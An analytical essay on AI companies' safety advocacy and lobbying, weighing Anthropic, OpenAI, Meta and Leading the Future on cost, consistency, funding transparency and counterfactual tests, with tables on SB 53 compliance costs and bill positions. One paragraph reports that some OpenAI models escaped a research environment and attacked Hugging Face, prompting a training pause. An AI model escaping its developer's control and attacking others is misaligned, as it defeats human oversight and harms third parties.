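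*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that a company can use safety work itself to avoid regulation. One example is evaluations, the tests that measure whether a model has dangerous abilities. Companies present their evaluations as rigorous, which supports relying on voluntary commitments, but they also call the science of evaluation "nascent", which supports waiting before passing laws. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the young science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had made a similar point in 2023. Governments and universities help improve the evaluations, which gives the voluntary system more credibility.

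Yew and Judge's best point is that a safeguard can work and still help a company keep control over the rules. They do not claim that the safety work is useless or that companies are insincere. The best reply is that Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked for binding law, so their safety work has not simply replaced regulation. But a company that asks for law can still try to have its existing practices written into it. One expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this because it forces competitors to spend as much as they do.

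### Why motive settles little

Knowing whether Anthropic's leaders cared only about profit or only about safety would not show whether outside testing of powerful models is a good idea or whether their bill is well written. Yew and Judge give an example of mixed interests from elsewhere in the industry. When Meta encrypts messages so that even it cannot read them, users gain privacy, and the company avoids the cost of responding to official requests for those messages.

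A rule can help both companies and the public. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. A regulator sets minimum safety standards, and the companies then decide how much to invest in safety and performance. Suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and performance compared with no regulation, because each company can rely on the other to meet its standard. Weak standards for the second company alone can make the technology less safe. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason for caution when developers ask governments to regulate only the uses of their AI systems.

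A company's interest in a policy therefore justifies examining the policy more carefully, but not rejecting it. The following tests concern conduct and likely effects, which outsiders can judge better than motives.

| Test | Better sign for safety | Better sign that the company comes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who bears the cost? | The funder would pay more or release models more slowly | The funder would avoid costs or liability |
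| Do rivals bear more? | Small competitors are exempt or pay proportionately less | The cost falls hardest on companies trying to catch up |
| Do positions match? | Public statements, private lobbying and funded groups agree | The company asks for less in private than in public |
| What happens when safety costs money? | The company gives up revenue or delays a product | The company weakens the safeguard |
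| How open and controlled is the funding? | The donor is known and the recipient can disagree | The donor is hidden and directs the message |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Better protection than without the spending | A weak rule in place of a stronger one |

### Who would pay for the rules

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company files with regulators before selling shares to the public. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), the company told investors that it had advocated rules that could "increase our compliance burdens" or slow its growth "relative to competitors". It added that regulators had used its disclosures to scrutinize it more closely than less transparent rivals.

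Companies can face lawsuits over false statements in such a filing, which makes it more reliable than an advertisement. But lawyers include almost any risk they can think of. The filing is good evidence that the rules could cost Anthropic something, but it contains no estimate of how much.

California's SB 53, the AI transparency law that took effect in 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The state can fine these large developers up to $1 million per violation.

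In the table, complying costs every company the same $10 million a year. That figure is invented and probably high for a law that mostly requires documents. The large developer's revenue is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | One maximum fine as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | $67.2 billion | 0.015% | 0.0015% |
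| Just above the revenue threshold | $600 million | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Small, if SB 53 had no thresholds | $50 million | 20% | 2% |
| Small, under the actual law | $50 million | None, or less if it trains a model above the computing threshold | None |

Without the thresholds, Sacks would have a very strong case, because the small developer would pay 20% of its revenue, more than 1,300 times the large developer's share. With the thresholds, the small developer has no duties unless it trains an extremely large model, and then only lighter ones, such as reporting serious incidents. Companies just above the revenue threshold have the best reason to complain, because their costs as a share of revenue are still 112 times the large developer's.

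This result supports Amodei's reply to Sacks, quoted by Kahn, that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors." It also shows that supporting SB 53 cost Anthropic very little, since the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of its revenue and the law largely requires what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Even its $40 million for Public First Action is only a little more than five hours of revenue. Anthropic's later framework would be more costly because its fines rise with global revenue. A 1% fine would be $672 million for the large developer.

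Sacks's objection that an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" is harder to answer. A startup with enough cash for a year would use a quarter of it during a three-month wait, while Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. Any system that requires a permit before release carries this danger. Anthropic's framework does not require one and exempts small companies, so the objection applies more to what a regulator might become than to what Anthropic has proposed.

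Kahn points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. That is a fair reply to the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, offers a better argument against Sacks. It says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. If so, lobbying for such barriers would make Anthropic unusual, and Sacks would need evidence specific to the company.

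The companies that favor lighter rules have a more obvious financial interest. Meta belongs to the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and other organizations that asked California in 2024 to exempt open-source models from parts of an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. Meta releases models that it calls open-source, so the exemptions would have reduced its costs. As the alliance argued, they would also have helped academics and small developers who build on such models.

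In 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected AI developers from liability for some catastrophic harms if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The best argument for such a bill is that clear standards encourage companies to adopt good practices by protecting those that do from ruinous lawsuits. But it would have moved much of the cost of a disaster from the developer to the victims. Anthropic opposed the bill even though it too would have benefited from the protection. On the cost test, this opposition is better evidence that Anthropic's advocacy serves safety than its support for SB 53 is.

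Blocking a law like SB 53 mainly helps the largest developers and their investors, including OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future says it is protecting startups from a patchwork of laws, but most startups are exempt from a law like SB 53, so blocking it saves them nothing.

### Whether positions match

State bills make it possible to compare companies on the same text over several years.

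| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta and Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Asked for major amendments in July; in August wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it and said Congress should regulate frontier AI | Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen Horowitz, later a backer of Leading the Future |
| California's SB 53 (2025, enacted) | Endorsed it before the final vote | Asked the governor to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying; welcomed the law after he signed it | Meta called it a positive step after the signing |
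| New York's RAISE Act (2025, enacted) | Clark criticized an earlier version; the company supported the final one | Supported the final version | Leading the Future opposed it and targeted its co-author, Alex Bores, but later endorsed it |

Anthropic opposed SB 1047 in a July letter but changed its position in August, after legislators had adopted many of its amendments. Even then, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that it was not certain the bill was worthwhile. Lansing writes that the company opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. This account omits the August change, but its description of SB 53 is fair, since that bill mostly requires disclosure.

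In its July letter, Anthropic objected to giving the state broad power to act before any harm had occurred, and wanted the law to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe instead. Two years later, it asked for a federal agency that could stop a dangerous model before it caused harm. Anthropic attributes the change to its models' new abilities. Critics can reply that the company wanted lighter rules when a bill was close to passing and stricter rules when Congress was unlikely to act.

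OpenAI's position has changed more. It opposed SB 1047 outright, tried to limit SB 53 and then endorsed several state bills in 2026. In Illinois, it supported both the liability protection and SB 315 in the same year. Leading the Future's nonprofit criticized SB 315's requirement for outside audits. A company could consistently want to be audited and then protected from lawsuits, but only the audits would have exposed OpenAI to more scrutiny.

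Leading the Future's endorsement of RAISE is difficult to reconcile with the more than $8 million it spent against Bores. The network's one good defense is that the law had changed. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign RAISE only after legislators accepted amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The network could honestly oppose the first version and accept the second. But if that explains its endorsement, it had less reason to defeat Bores once the law was acceptable.

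Meta's spending mostly matches its statements, since it says it wants fewer state restrictions and funds candidates who agree. This consistency makes Meta easier to predict, but it isn't evidence that the policy is safe. The public record contains too little of what its lobbyists say privately about these bills for a fuller judgment.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The best evidence on private lobbying is a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress confidentially, which Politico published in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says the bill's main condition is that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come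 from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Under the draft bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

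An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill represented the proposals in the framework that the company had been promoting since June. The general design matches, but the bill seems to set a higher standard for blocking a model. The framework would let an agency act when an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, while the bill seems to require an imminent risk, and a risk can be significant long before it is imminent. The bill's standard also fits poorly with Amodei's comparison of these models to airplanes, since governments ground unsafe airplanes before a crash is imminent.

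*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argued that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that other safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

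One reasonable argument for limiting the government's power to block models is that an official with broad power could use it to punish a developer for its politics. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and in August a federal court found that the government had retaliated against the company in another dispute. But a law could prevent such abuse in other ways, such as by requiring a judge's approval, without making the government wait for an imminent disaster.

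Yew and Judge compare industry-backed evaluators to credit-rating agencies paid by the banks whose bonds they rated. Even without a bonus for each good rating, an agency knew that a strict one might lose it the next contract. Banning payments that depend on results would not remove this pressure. A government office that assigned evaluators to companies and collected the fees would do more to reduce it.

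The draft counts against Anthropic on the consistency test because the company was publicly asking for government power to stop dangerous models while privately proposing a narrower power than many of its supporters expected. The revision counts somewhat in its favor, but it came only after the leak. Outsiders can't conclude from the leak that Anthropic is less consistent than OpenAI, Meta or Leading the Future, because they know less about comparable drafts from those organizations.

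### What companies do when safety costs money

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is its best evidence on this test. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department declared it a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal court found retaliation and largely sided with Anthropic, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to hear the case.

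Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.3% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The designation could cost much more if it scares off other customers, as the company warned investors. Anthropic could have avoided these losses by accepting the government's terms. Refusing may also have won it customers and helped it recruit engineers, but it could not have been sure of either. But the dispute was about how a customer could use the models, so it is only indirect evidence of why Anthropic funds advocacy.

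Anthropic also told investors that its policy positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment over government contracts or staff visas. It expects to continue its advocacy anyway (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A company concerned only with short-term profits would probably say less about regulation while Trump was in office. Sacks could answer that the backlash is worth risking if the eventual rules protect a company already valued at $965 billion.

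The evidence on slowing AI development is less favorable. In June, days after starting the process of selling shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Mowshowitz, who follows AI safety closely, concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down alone and was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. His reading may partly reflect the document's purpose, since investors want to know how a company will make money.

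The condition is sensible because if Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, it might lose its influence without making AI any safer. But Anthropic gives up nothing until the others agree, so the proposal is weak evidence of what the company would sacrifice.

OpenAI has also made a sacrifice for safety. In July 2026 some of its models escaped a research environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it added safeguards, Kahn reports. Delaying models puts a company at a disadvantage in a close race. But the pause followed a public failure, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI responds to an incident than of how it weighs safety beforehand.

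The disputes over these policies include no comparable public case of Meta giving up substantial AI revenue for safety, though this does not prove that the company never would. Leading the Future does not develop models, so it cannot face that choice. An observer would have to look at what its backers do in their own companies.

### Who can see and control the money

How open a funder is about its spending often doesn't indicate how much control it has over the message. Meta openly funds super PACs that it controls. OpenAI closely controlled its California child-safety coalition but was less open about its role. Leading the Future names its super PAC's donors but not all of its nonprofit's. Anthropic disclosed its gifts to Public First Action and left the message to the group.

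Anthropic therefore does best on this test for its own money, though the nonprofit's other donors remain unknown. An observer could also check whether Public First Action ever publicly disagrees with Anthropic. The leaked draft was a good opportunity to do so, since the group opposes overriding state laws without stronger federal safeguards.

### What would have happened otherwise

Whether Anthropic's draft bill serves safety depends heavily on what Congress would pass without it. If Congress would otherwise pass nothing, outside evaluations and even a narrow power to block models could be an improvement, provided they outweigh the loss of the state laws the bill would override. If Congress would otherwise pass the FRONTIER Act, the draft could make the public less safe by giving hesitant legislators an easier option, which is Hashim's worry. The Democrats' victory in November made stronger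 legislation more likely, so a weak bill looks worse now than it did in October.

SB 1047 raises the same problem. Anthropic's amendments weakened the bill, and one reason to accept them was that a weaker bill was more likely to become law. Newsom vetoed it anyway, so the amendments gained California no protection in 2024, though the debate may have made it easier to pass SB 53 a year later. Nobody knows whether the governor would have signed the bill if Anthropic had supported it without reservations from the start.

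An observer can compare OpenAI's Illinois liability bill with the ordinary law that would apply without it. Under ordinary law, courts could hold a developer responsible for negligence. A bill that shielded developers from liability for everything except intentional or reckless conduct would therefore leave victims worse off, unless the reports it required prevented enough disasters to make up for the lost protection. Supporters would need evidence that the reports would do so, and publishing a report is a small change for a company that already publishes them.

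Meta and Leading the Future can argue that their spending prevents badly written laws. To test this, a researcher could collect the bills they opposed and ask independent experts to judge each bill's likely benefits and harms without knowing who had taken which side. If the two mostly blocked bills that the experts also thought harmful, the charge of regulatory capture would be much weaker. The researcher could also compare a bill's drafts from before and after a company sent letters about it, to see whether the company's amendments fixed mistakes or removed protections. For SB 1047, both the letters and the drafts are public. For federal bills, the drafts that companies give to congressional staff usually become public only when someone leaks them.
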